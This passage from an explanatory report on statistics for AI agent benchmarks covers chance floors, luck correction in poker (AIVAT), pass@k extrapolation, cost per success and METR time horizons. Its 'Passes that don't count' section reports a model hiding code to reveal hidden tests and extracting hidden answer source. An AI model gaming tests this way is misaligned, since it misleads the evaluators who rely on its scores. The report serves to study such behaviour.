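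The last column also shows why c is hard to detect. A shallow slope gives pass rates within about four percentage points of those from a high floor at every ability tested. Telling the two apart with these five agents would take several hundred runs per agent. Testing more extreme agents would take fewer runs because, for example, at an ability of 5 the true rate is 98% but the two-parameter fit gives 84%.

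A task that every agent passes half the time by pure chance causes a different problem. The one-parameter model gives it a difficulty near the average ability. Ge and colleagues use the model to build a shortened test, choosing the task with the highest P(1 − P), where P is the predicted success rate. This quantity peaks at P = 0.5, so for an average agent the coin-flip task would appear to be the most informative in the benchmark, even though it carries no information about ability. The risk is small on SWE-bench Verified, where they tried the method, because random patches almost never pass, but it could be serious on a set of games.

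A model can predict well and still make this kind of error. For combinations of model and scaffold that were missing from the training data, Ge and colleagues' model scored 0.93 on SWE-bench Verified, against 0.85 for simply predicting each task's average pass rate. The score is the chance that a successful run had a higher predicted success rate than a failed one, so it depends only on the order of the predictions. A curve that falls to zero when it should level off at 20% still puts weak agents below strong ones, so the score barely changes.

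Combining repeated runs into one result can also hide a floor in the pass rate before a model is fitted. Agents attempt each Terminal-Bench 2.0 task several times, and Ge and colleagues recorded a pass if at least half the attempts succeeded. With five attempts, an agent that passes 20% of the time by luck would get a recorded pass only 6% of the time, and one with a 70% chance of passing would get one 84% of the time. They also ran an analysis that counts every attempt separately and reached the same broad conclusions about predicting difficulty. That analysis is the better starting point for finding tasks passed by chance.

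### Fixing the floor at a measured value

If the data can't determine c, an evaluator can measure the chance floor with blind policies, fix c at that value, and estimate only a and b. Choi recommends something similar for very easy exam questions, with c set to 1 divided by the number of options. Getting c right matters much more for understanding the task than for scoring whoever takes it. In Choi's simulations, the typical error in estimates of people's abilities was 0.0825 with c fixed at its true value and 0.0831 with c estimated.

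The weakness is that a weak agent is not a blind policy. OpenGameEval has a striking example. Turkel and colleagues ran a do-nothing agent and found that it passed four of the 84 main tasks every time, because the untouched game already met the conditions that the checks look for. That makes the measured floor 100%. With c = 1 the formula predicts that every agent always passes, and a single failure would be impossible. Yet the models failed three of the four tasks on 9% to 22% of attempts, by breaking something that worked. (On the fourth, all 13 models passed all 16 times.)

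A weak agent may also score below the floor because it doesn't know which blind policy sets it. If pressing one key 50 times wins a game, an agent that tries a mix of actions may still lose every time. Similarly, exam answers that are wrong but designed to look attractive can make people with a little knowledge score below the guessing rate. Leaked solutions have the opposite effect, since a weak model that has memorized the answer will beat every blind policy.

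As a compromise, an evaluator could treat the measured floor as evidence about c, not as its exact value. In Choi's analysis, the prior that favoured values near 0.2 had about the same weight as 30 observations, with six passes and 24 failures. An evaluator with 300 runs of a random policy could similarly count them as only 30, so that results from real weak agents can move the estimate away from the random policy's success rate.

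### Flat and falling curves

Discrimination is a more direct diagnostic than the guessing parameter c, because a chance-driven task by definition has a nearly flat curve. When Turkel and colleagues fitted a two-parameter model to their results, discrimination was almost unrelated to the pass rate among the 22 tasks of middling difficulty (rank correlation 0.12). Picking tasks that agents pass about half the time is therefore not a good way to find tasks that separate stronger agents from weaker ones.

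The tasks that did separate the models all had prompts that implied a requirement without stating it. One task asks for a player to bounce after shooting the ground nearby, which implies that shooting a wall or the sky should not cause a bounce. Only 19% of attempts passed, but the stronger models passed much more reliably.

A task's curve can also be flat because the statistical model assumes a single ability and the task depends on some other skill. This happens often in OpenGameEval. The five leading AI models had almost the same overall pass rate, about 51%, but a typical pair of them differed significantly on 17 of the 84 tasks. If the models in each pair had been identical, chance would have produced 0.6 such differences on average. Claude Opus 4.8 was best at changing scenes but fifth at writing scripts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was first at scripts and eighth at scenes.

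Repeated runs can distinguish a task that agents pass by chance from one that depends on some trait other than overall ability. If passing is down to chance, all agents have about the same true success rate, and their observed rates differ only through random variation. With 16 attempts at a true rate of 50%, the observed rate has a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points. If one agent passes 15 times out of 16 and another passes twice, the task depends on something about the agents, though not necessarily their overall ability.

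Negative discrimination means that weaker agents do better on a task. In an exam, the usual cause is a wrong answer key. In an agent benchmark, it could be a faulty scorer, a safety filter that stops only the strongest models, or a task where the best move is to do nothing. Many fitted models can't produce negative values. Turkel and colleagues note that their model allows only positive values of a, the discrimination parameter, and Choi's model has the same restriction. In such models, a task that favours weak agents gets a value near zero and looks merely uninformative.

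Choi's remedy is to screen the tasks before fitting, by correlating the results on each task with the total scores. Li and colleagues did this and dropped every question whose correlation was below 0.1, along with those that more than 95% of AI models got right. Their study is the one large comparison of statistical models with and without the guessing parameter c, and it removed the most suspicious questions before estimating c. With 3,000 AI models, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.02, so a cut-off of 0.1 makes sense. With 13, the standard error is about 0.29, and the same cut-off would discard good tasks and keep bad ones almost at random.

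In small samples, a task's estimated discrimination can also come mostly from the prior. Every model failed the same six OpenGameEval tasks on every attempt. Those results show only that each task's curve stays near zero over the range of tested abilities. They fit a steep curve that starts to rise just beyond the best model, but also a shallow one that rises much further out. A Bayesian model still estimates a for these tasks, but the estimate comes almost entirely from the prior and the slopes of the other tasks. A ranking by discrimination could therefore place an unsolved task in the middle, as if it separated agents reasonably well.

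Turkel and colleagues avoid this by fitting the model with two priors and singling out the tasks whose discrimination is clearly above the median under both. Seven tasks qualify, with pass rates from 14% to 90%.

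## How is luck removed from results in games of cards and dice?

In a game of cards or dice, an evaluator knows the probability of every deal and roll in advance and can see afterwards which ones came up. The evaluator can therefore calculate how lucky a player was and subtract that luck from the score, instead of inferring it from patterns in the results, as in item response theory.

Most work on removing luck from results comes from poker, where luck can hide even large differences in skill. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) describes a match in which the poker program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over 13 days. Claudico lost by a margin that professionals consider huge, but the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

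### Playing the same deal twice

The simplest method is duplicate play, used in bridge tournaments, in which different players get the same cards. In a two-player game, the agents play each deal twice, swapping seats in between, so each gets the better cards once. Softmax does this in OS Poker, an environment where the competitors are prompts for the model Claude. An agent can play both sides of a deal if it starts each hand with an empty memory, whereas a person would remember the cards.

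Suppose a baseline player wins 10 chips with a good deal and loses 10 with a bad one. An agent that always does one chip worse wins 9 or loses 11. We can learn almost nothing about the agent from a single hand, but over one good deal and one bad one it loses 2 chips, or 1 per hand.

The same idea works in any environment that draws its random events from a seed. An evaluator gives two agents the same seeds and compares their results seed by seed. If each agent's results have variance σ² and the two agents' results on the same seed have correlation ρ, then

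variance of the difference = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

per pair of runs. With ρ at 0.5, pairing halves the number of runs a comparison needs. With ρ at 0, it achieves nothing.

Duplicate play removes only the luck that both agents share. If one agent folds a hand that the other plays to the end, a lucky last card helps only the agent that kept playing.

### Subtracting the luck of each event

A more general method is the control variate, a quantity that has a known average and tends to rise and fall with the result. In a game, it can measure how much each random event helped the player.

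Let u(a) be an estimate of the player's final result if a random event has outcome a, and let p(a) be the known probability of that outcome. If the actual outcome is o, the luck in that event is

luck = u(o) − Σ p(a)u(a)

The luck in a random event is the estimated value of the actual outcome minus the average estimated value of all possible outcomes. The corrected result is the observed result minus the total luck from all random events.

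Over many plays, the average of u(o) is also Σ p(a)u(a), so the average luck is zero and the corrected result has the same average as the raw one. This holds for any estimates u, even poor ones, as long as the evaluator fixes them before the event. The quality of the estimates affects only how much the corrected results vary, as the example with good and bad deals shows.

| Estimated value of a good / bad deal | Corrected results | Average | Standard deviation |
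|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | +9 and −11 | −1 | 10 |
| +10 / −10 | −1 and −1 | −1 | 0 |
| +5 / −5 | +4 and −6 | −1 | 5 |
| −10 / +10 (the wrong way round) | +19 and −21 | −1 | 20 |

Getting the standard error down to half a chip takes 400 hands with raw results, one hand with perfect estimates, and 1,600 hands with the reversed estimates.

If the evaluator also scales the correction to minimize the variance, the share that remains is 1 − r², where r is the correlation between luck and result. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variance, and one of 0.99 leaves 2%.

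The method also works when the result is only a win or a loss, in which case the estimate u is the chance of winning. If a roll of the dice raises that chance from 48% to 60%, the evaluator subtracts 0.12 from the final score of 1 or 0. On a task where agents guess between two doors, every corrected result would be exactly 0.5 for strong and weak agents alike, so a few runs would show that the outcome depends on chance.

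### Luck in the players' choices

Poker results depend on luck in the players' choices as well as in the cards, because good players bluff at random so that opponents can't read their bets. If the evaluator knows a player's strategy, meaning the probability of each action in each situation, that player's choices are also random events with known probabilities, and the same correction applies. AIVAT, which Burch and colleagues introduced, corrects for both the cards and these choices.

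AIVAT also uses the fact that cards are hidden. The opponent can't see the known player's cards, so would have acted the same way whatever they were. AIVAT therefore replaces the result of a hand with an average over all the cards the known player could have held, weighted by how likely each possibility was given that player's actions.

Burch and colleagues compared these corrections over a million hands played between two copies of a poker program. The last column is calculated from the standard deviations they report.

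| Correction | Hands needed, compared with raw results |
|---|---|
| Cards only | 67% |
| Cards, averaged over hidden hands | 38% |
| AIVAT | 10% |

Burch and colleagues then applied AIVAT to DeepStack, a program that played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals in 2016. Poker players measure results in big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand) per 100 hands, or bb/100. DeepStack won 49.2 bb/100 in raw chips, with a 95% interval of ±22.0, and the corrected figure was 48.6 ± 4.0. Burch and colleagues report that AIVAT needs 44 times fewer hands for the same precision, although these two intervals imply about 30.

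The correction mattered most for results against individual opponents. With it, DeepStack led all 11 professionals who finished their 3,000 hands, and its lead was statistically significant against ten of them. In raw chips, its lead was significant against only four, and it lost to three.

DeepStack also played 28 matches that each continued until one side ran out of chips, and it won 14. Based on wins and losses alone, its estimated chance of winning a match was 50%, give or take 20 points. AIVAT used each player's share of the chips as an estimate of their chance of winning, and gave 59%, give or take 1.8 points. Counting wins would take nearly 3,000 matches to reach that precision.

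Results like these depend on accurate value estimates. In Leduc hold'em, a tiny poker variant used in research, AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 99.8% when both players followed the strategy used to compute the estimates. When the opponent called or raised at random instead, the reduction was between 48% and 75%, depending on whose strategy the evaluator knew.

### Language models at the poker table

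*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) used AIVAT to test language models at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Each model played 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, a program that approximates an equilibrium strategy, one that no opponent can beat on average. The evaluators know their own program's strategy, so they don't need the language model's probabilities, but any luck in the model's own choices stays in the score.

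The margins of error published with the headline results are one standard error for some models and about two for others. The table gives one standard error for every model, and all figures are in bb/100.

| Agent | Raw chips | Corrected | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, highest reasoning setting | −26.3 | −16.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | +29.1 | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
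| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.4 | −30.8 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o | −58.7 | −60.9 | 7.6 |
| Always folds | −63.1 | −64.6 | 1.7 |
| Random actions | −301.7 | −284.9 | 15.1 |

GPT-5.4 scored +29.1 in raw chips against a superhuman program, nearly six times the margin that a strong professional usually earns. In the benchmark's detailed results, averaging over all the cards the program could have held lowers that score to +5.5. Subtracting 9.6 for lucky cards and 13.8 for choices by the program that happened to favor GPT-5.4 gives −17.8.

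Provost and colleagues say that AIVAT needs a tenth as many hands, the figure that Burch and colleagues found for poker programs. The reduction in Provost and colleagues' test was probably larger. If it were only tenfold, the gap between GPT-5.4's raw and corrected scores would be about four standard errors of the raw score, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance. In *AV-AIVAT*, Li, Chen and Huang (2026) measured a median 54-fold reduction in variance for 15 other language-model agents that played against the same program.

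GPT-4o played no better than an agent that folds every hand, whose score is −64.6. GPT-4o's score is −64.9 in the main results but −60.9 in the detailed ones, which is about what the corrections listed there add up to. With a standard error of 7.6, neither score is distinguishable from that of always folding.

Removing the luck of the cards isn't enough to rank models with close scores. GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 are 1.8 points apart, and the standard error of that difference is 4.8. Each model would have to play about 280,000 hands to have an 80% chance of confirming a true gap of this size. At the benchmark's prices, that would cost more than $100,000 for GPT-5.4 alone.

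Newer models lose less. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) reports −13.2 for GPT-5.5 and −17.0 for Claude Opus 4.7 with ordinary prompts. With the paper's scaffold, which analyses each situation and shows the model only the relevant rules, written by expert players, GPT-5.5 improved to −5.7 and Claude Opus 4.7 to −8.7. If the published margins are one standard error, GPT-5.5's gain is a little over two standard errors, and Claude Opus 4.7's could easily be chance. Both models predate GPT-6 Astra. According to GTO Wizard's undated *AI Poker Leaderboard*, no language model has yet beaten the program.

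A precise score can still miss part of a player's ability. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents, so a model loses nothing by being predictable. Provost and colleagues found that the language models mixed their actions too little and that a clever opponent could probably exploit them easily.

Evaluators can remove much less of the luck when models play each other. In Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, for example, 17 models played 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables, and GPT-5.2 finished first. Unless evaluators know at least one player's action probabilities, they can use only duplicate play and the correction for cards. In Burch and colleagues' test, the correction for cards reduced the number of hands needed by only a third.

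### Choosing the estimates in advance

The proof that corrected results are unbiased assumes that the value estimates don't depend on the results. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) violated this assumption on purpose. They took 10,000 published hands between the poker program Pluribus and human professionals, and chose value estimates that made the corrected results vary as little as possible. Every player then appeared to win more than 200 bb/100, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. For each player, they could also choose estimates that made the player appear to have won, and others that made the same player appear to have lost, both with p-values below 10⁻⁶⁰.

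In the example with good and bad deals, suppose an agent happens to get three good deals and one bad one. Its raw average is +4, and the right estimates, +10 and −10, correct it to −1. An evaluator who has seen the deals could instead choose +50 and −50 to get −21, or reverse the signs to get +29. The wide spread of the four corrected results would reveal the manipulation. But in real poker, most hands include situations that occur in no other hand, so an evaluator can adjust nearly every result separately and make them all agree.

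Kim and Sandholm conclude that evaluators should set the estimates before they see the data. They find no fault in the original analysis of Pluribus, which lost 7.0 big blinds per 100 hands in raw chips but was ahead by 4.8 after adjustment with AIVAT.

Kim and Sandholm's own estimates, trained on little data and used to correct only for the cards, raised the standard error from 8.8 to 9.9 bb/100. Giving less weight to hands with uncertain estimates reduced it to 7.5. They describe this as a 43% saving in hands, but compared with raw chips the saving is about 27%. Weighting can also introduce bias if the uncertain hands tend to have better or worse results than the others.

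### Stopping as soon as the result is clear

Poker hands cost money, so evaluators are tempted to stop once a result looks significant. An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of excluding the true value at a single check, and checking after every hand creates thousands of opportunities for that error. Li, Chen and Huang simulated 2,000 leaderboard entries with no true advantage. An evaluator who checked after every hand from the 30th onwards and stopped at the first significant result wrongly declared a win or a loss for 61% of them within 5,000 hands.

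AV-AIVAT combines AIVAT with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one after each hand, with at most a 5% chance that any of them ever excludes the true value. These intervals are wider than ordinary confidence intervals. The value estimates can improve during the test, as long as the estimates for each hand use only earlier hands. In a Leduc test with a target precision of ±0.1 chips, improving the estimates this way cut the typical number of hands from 3,078 to 2,280. With perfect estimates, it was 1,786.

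*AV-AIVAT* offers two versions of the interval. The faster one is only approximately valid. It gave false alarms for 10.4% of the simulated entries, about double the intended rate, and detected a true advantage of 10 big blinds per 100 hands in 81% of entries within 5,000 hands.

The headline 74-fold reduction in hands also comes from the faster version. It applies to a precision of ±1 big blind per hand (±100 bb/100), which is too coarse to distinguish GPT-5.3 from an agent that always folds.

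The exact version needs a firm limit on how large a corrected result can be, and that limit sets a minimum number of hands for any given interval width. With a limit of 200 big blinds per hand, reaching ±100 bb/100 takes at least 2,951 hands, however little the results vary. AIVAT therefore reduced the number of hands needed by a factor of only 1.37. Li, Chen and Huang proved a limit for Leduc hold'em but not for Texas hold'em, so even this version has no exact guarantee for Texas hold'em.

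### Software, websites and networks

Subtracting luck requires known probabilities for the random events and useful value estimates that are fixed in advance. Duplicate play needs no estimates, but the environment must be able to replay the same events for another agent. Most agent benchmarks meet these conditions only in part.

In a coding task, the environment contains few random events, so most of the variation comes from the model's own choice of tokens. Anyone who runs an open-weight model at a temperature above 0 can record the probability of each token, so in principle the correction could treat tokens like a poker player's bets. In practice, a run may contain tens of thousands of tokens, each with thousands of alternatives, and the correction needs an estimate of the agent's chance of passing after every one. Correcting only the important choices can leave most of the luck in place.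 If an agent is equally likely to search one file or a whole directory, and then passes 20% or 60% of the time respectively, correcting for that choice with perfect estimates would remove only a sixth of the variance. At temperature 0 even this is impossible, because nobody knows the probabilities of the rounding differences that make runs diverge.

A live website has the same problem, since the probabilities of slow responses and refused requests are unknown. Luck is easier to correct for on a simulated site that fails at a rate the evaluator has set. In principle, it is also easier to correct for with a simulated customer like the one in τ-bench, if the evaluator runs the model behind it and can record its probabilities. That customer would play the same role as GTO Wizard's program, although estimating the value of every possible reply would be much harder than in poker.

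The method carries over best to random starting conditions, such as the layout of a simulated network. If an agent passes 80% of the time on half the layouts and 20% on the other half, the choice of layout accounts for 36% of the variance in its results. An evaluator could subtract that variance using estimates from earlier agents' results. Running every layout equally often also removes it, without the need for estimates.

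Running two agents on the same seeds also gives them the same starting conditions, but they soon stop getting the same random numbers. Many simulators draw numbers from a single random sequence whenever something uncertain happens. If one agent scans an extra machine and uses up a number, every later event in its run gets a different number than it would in the other agent's run. Designers can prevent this by tying each number to a particular event, such as the third login attempt on the mail server. Even then, agents that attack different machines have few events in common.

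Setting the same seed for the models' own sampling doesn't help much either. Two models assign different probabilities to each token, so the same random number can pick different words.

An evaluator can measure the possible benefit of pairing before building a paired test by running one agent several times on each of several environment seeds and calculating the intraclass correlation, with seeds as the groups. If seeds account for 10% of the variance for both agents, pairing can reduce the number of runs by at most 10%. In most coding tasks, the environment hardly varies, so seeds probably account for close to none of the variance.

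## What does one success show about an agent's ability?

Suppose an agent breaks into a test network once in a hundred runs. An evaluator can't subtract the effect of luck the way one can in poker, because nobody knows the odds of every event in those runs. The evaluator therefore has to decide what the success supports. It might show that the agent can do the task at all, that it does the task reliably, or that it passed by solving the problem the task poses.

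One valid success shows that an agent can do a task if a blind policy would be very unlikely to succeed in the same number of attempts. Measuring how reliably the agent succeeds requires repeated runs of the same task. Even repeated successes don't show that it passed for the right reasons, because a trick that exploits the scorer may work every time. Someone has to examine how the agent passed to find that out.

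### Search or ability

An agent that passes 1% of the time will usually pass eventually. Its chance of at least one success in 300 independent attempts is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

and it has an even chance of succeeding within 69.

On one view, a success obtained this way is only search. A student who hands in 300 different answers to an exam question doesn't know the answer, even if one of them is right. On some tasks a blind policy would do as well. A random player wins the opening level of the ARC-AGI-3 game ls20 once in 355 plays on average, so it has a 57% chance of winning at least once in 300. An agent with one win in 300 plays has shown no skill. It would need four wins to meet the usual 5% significance level, since random play produces at least three wins in 5.4% of sets of 300 plays and at least four in 1.1%.

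The opposing view is that search counts as ability when results are easy to check and failures do little harm. A programmer with a good test suite can throw away 299 broken patches, and the one that works is as useful as if it had come first. Search can also take a lot of skill. The chance of producing a particular 20-character fix by typing random characters from the 95 printable ones on a keyboard is below 1 in 10^39, so an agent that finds the fix in 1% of its attempts has done almost all of the narrowing down itself.

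The case for counting search seems right where both conditions hold, but a rare success demands a very good check. Suppose the check accepts every correct result and also wrongly accepts a share f of the bad ones. If the agent's success rate is p, the share of accepted results that are correct is

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

If an agent succeeds on 1% of its attempts and the check wrongly accepts 1% of its failures, about half of the accepted results are wrong. With the same check, only about 1% of accepted results are wrong for an agent that succeeds half the time.

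Some work is expensive to check. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI agents carry out long tasks on their own, asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its researchers score the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of them useful. Someone who hoped to get a useful design from 300 attempts would have to pay an expert to read all 300.

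### Tasks that never fall

The 95% figure also assumes a 1% success rate on the task in question. An average of 1% over a benchmark doesn't imply a 1% rate on each task, as three imaginary benchmarks of 100 tasks show.

| Success rates | Average | Tasks solved at least once in 300 attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% on every task | 1% | 95 |
| 10% on ten tasks, 0% on the rest | 1% | 10 |
| 100% on one task, 0% on the rest | 1% | 1 |

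Attempts at any one task may well be independent, but if an evaluator doesn't know the task's success rate, each failure lowers the estimated chance that the next attempt will succeed. Suppose success rates across tasks follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with an average of 1% and about two-thirds of tasks below 0.1%. The first attempt at a randomly chosen task has a 1% chance of success. After 300 failures, the next attempt has a 0.03% chance, because the task is probably one of the very hard ones. With these success rates, 300 attempts per task would solve about 29% of the tasks, and 3,000 would solve about 44%.

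The standard way to estimate pass@k, which counts subsets of runs, needs at least k runs of each task. Evaluators can rarely run thousands of attempts per task, so they have to extrapolate to large k. A common method is to fit a power law to the values of pass@k for small k and extend it. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) identify several problems with this method in *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. The values for different k come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated, and those errors differ in size, which ordinary regression ignores. A power law may also hold only at values of k much larger than any in the data, if it holds at all.

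Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a beta distribution directly to the number of passes and attempts on each task. The prediction is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution of p. Like other hierarchical models, this one does not treat a task with no passes as impossible. The researchers tested the method on maths problems, programming contests and requests for harmful content, using 10,000 held-back answers per problem as the ground truth. It predicted at least as well as earlier methods for every model, budget and value of k they tried.

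That test used a language model's answers to prompts. Agent benchmarks add a difficulty because they may contain broken tasks that no agent can pass. A beta distribution can give many tasks a success rate close to zero but none a rate of exactly zero, so the predicted pass@k always climbs towards 100% as k grows. If 40% of a benchmark's tasks are broken, the real pass@k levels off at 60%. A small sample of attempts can't distinguish a broken task from one with a success rate of 1 in 10,000.

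The same problem affects how Kazdan and colleagues allocate attempts. Their rule gives the next attempt to the task with the fewest successes, and ties go to the task with the fewest attempts. As long as any task remains unsolved, solved tasks get no further attempts, and impossible tasks can use up all the remaining ones. In their theorem, which covers a simpler estimator, impossible tasks get no attempts, and tasks with a success rate of 1/(2k) get the most. That rate is 0.5% when k is 100. They also acknowledge that their data make it hard to separate the benefit of the sampling rule from that of the beta model.

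### The price of a rare success

Even an accurate pass@k shows little about whether the attempts are affordable. *When Success Rates Mislead*, a proposal from Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, recommends also reporting the expected cost per success. This is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful ones. The proposal gives two examples from the company's own challenges, both for a leading model of the time.

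| Challenge | Success rate | Cost per run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit a misused encryption scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $224 |
| Move through a network and exploit a publicly known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $965 |

The challenge with the higher success rate costs over four times as much to solve. Irregular argues that evaluators should regard both as practically solved, since many criminals could afford either sum.

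The cost of a success can vary widely around the average. At a success rate of 1.7%, an attacker who spends the average of $224 has a 64% chance of succeeding, and a 95% chance takes about $670. The estimate is also imprecise when it rests on few successes. A rate of 4.16%, for example, could come from one success in 24 runs. The 95% interval for the success rate would then run from 0.1% to 21%, and the expected cost could be anything from $190 to $38,000.

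When no run solves a challenge, Irregular asks evaluators to state how much they spent before giving up. By the rule of three, they can then be 95% confident that the expected cost per success is more than a third of that amount. This lower bound is about $3,300 if they spent $10,000, but only 67 cents if they spent $2.

Irregular also describes a complete absence of successes, unlike any rate above zero, as a likely capability threshold. This distinction is hard to draw from a limited number of runs, because an agent with a true success rate of 1% has a 37% chance of failing all of 100 runs.

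Expected cost is a useful measure when an attacker tries many systems and loses nothing by failing. But a failed attack on a single well-defended target may alert the defenders or permanently close the route. Irregular accepts that the chance of success in the first few attempts matters more in such cases. Dollar costs also fall as models get cheaper, so Irregular suggests publishing token counts alongside them.

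### Success at 50% and at 80%

An agent can be the first to solve a task in a test suite and still be a poor choice for the job. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release, and the model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed. But it occasionally misread detailed instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on a more open-ended research task. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

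Showing that an agent is reliable takes many runs. Fourteen passes in a row show with 95% confidence that its success rate is above 80%, but showing that the rate is above 99% takes 299 in a row.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates its best-known measure, the time horizon. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, runs the agent six times on each task, and fits a curve for the agent's success rate against human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%. Both measure how long tasks take a human expert, not how long an agent can work alone.

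Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these figures from METR's data file as of 6 October 2026, with 95% intervals in brackets. The ratios in the last column are calculated from them.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4) | 49 min (21–105) | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 h (3.3–13.6) | 66 min (32–132) | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6) | 70 min (27–170) | 10.3 |
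| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 h (3.9–11.6) | 90 min (52–159) | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 h (3.1–12.8) | 54 min (24–109) | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 h (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 h (1.6–6.7) | 5.6 |

All of these models are well behind the frontier of December 2026. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks, only five of which take a person that long. On 20 November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America.

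Claude Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but a shorter 80% horizon. The intervals overlap too much to establish which model is ahead on either measure. Still, the figures illustrate how a model can lead on the headline 50% horizon but offer no advantage to someone who needs work done correctly 80% of the time.

Because both horizons come from one curve, the gap between them measures only how steeply the curve falls:

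success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^s)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, H is the 50% horizon, and s is the steepness. The ratio of the two horizons is 4^(1/s), so a ratio of 5.6 means s is about 0.8. Doubling the task length then multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.7.

Extending the same curve to 99% would give the early Mythos Preview a horizon of about three and a half minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort it. The shape of the curve is also doubtful in that range. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. A curve that assumes difficulty rises steadily can't locate a horizon precisely between those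 lengths.

The 80% figures are also disputed. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis using item response theory, estimates that they are off by an order of magnitude. Errors in the human times matter less for the gap between the two horizons than for the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimates that a systematic error in those times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If such an error scaled the times for all tasks by the same factor, it would scale both horizons equally and leave their ratio unchanged.

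More importantly, the gap doesn't measure how consistently an agent performs on any one task. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reported that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had a 50% chance of success, about 97% of the tasks would have had mixed results over six runs. A 50% success rate at that length therefore mostly reflects which tasks the agent can do. The pass@5 and pass^5 results on SWE-bench suggested the same for coding agents.

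So a company that wants to give an agent one particular job can't infer the agent's reliability from the job's length, because the agent might always succeed at that job or always fail. Even if the agent passed six out of six trials of the job itself, the company could conclude with 95% confidence only that the success rate is above 61%.

### Passes that don't count

Even repeated success may not show that an agent can do a task, because the agent may have cheated. METR (2026) found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

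METR usually scores such runs as failures, which gives the model a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40. Leaving the runs out gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because it removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

More runs would not resolve uncertainty about whether a pass counts as a real success. METR flags suspicious runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and then has several people review them. Metavert reports that in one review, METR rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

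An agent can succeed at a task without having the ability the task is meant to measure. Cheating is the clearest case, but an agent may also follow the rules and pass because the tests are too weak to catch a partial fix, or because it tried things until something worked.

### Lucky passes

Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, tried to find such runs automatically. (Their system is unrelated to the *AgentLens* of Podivilov and colleagues.) They started with 2,614 runs by eight models on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, all using the OpenHands scaffold. For 47 of the tasks, they had at least five passing runs to use as references. Those 47 tasks provided 1,815 runs, of which 1,136 passed.

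The system first labels each action as exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration (bookkeeping and planning). The label depends on the agent's earlier actions. For example, reading a file counts as exploration at the start of a run, but as verification if the agent has just edited that file.

Next, the system merges five passing runs of the same task into a branching graph. Equivalent actions share a point on the graph, and different approaches form separate branches. The run under evaluation is never part of its own graph. The system then scores the run from 0 to 100:

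| Component | Weight |
|---|---|
| Share of the closest reference path that the run covers | 25% |
| Coherence: forward progress, with few backward steps or blind retries | 25% |
| Share of the reference's kinds of action that the run includes | 18% |
| Similarity in the order of those kinds of action | 12% |
| Match with the individual reference actions and their order | 10% |
| Whether the run passed | 10% |

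A passing run is "Ideal" if it scores 70 or more, "Lucky" if it scores below 47, and "Solid" otherwise. There were 229 Ideal passes (20.2%), 785 Solid (69.1%) and 122 Lucky (10.7%). The Lucky share ranged from 0.5% of passes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

These shares depend on the cut-off of 47. It comes from a different score, which the researchers had tuned on a pilot set to separate passing runs from failing ones. When they rebuilt the graphs from other models' runs, the Lucky share fell to 8.3%.

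The 122 Lucky passes are a mixed group:

| Type | Passes | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 42 | Retried or went in circles until something worked |
| Incomplete fix | 41 | Made a partial fix that the tests did not catch |
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | Made a quick fix and never tested it |
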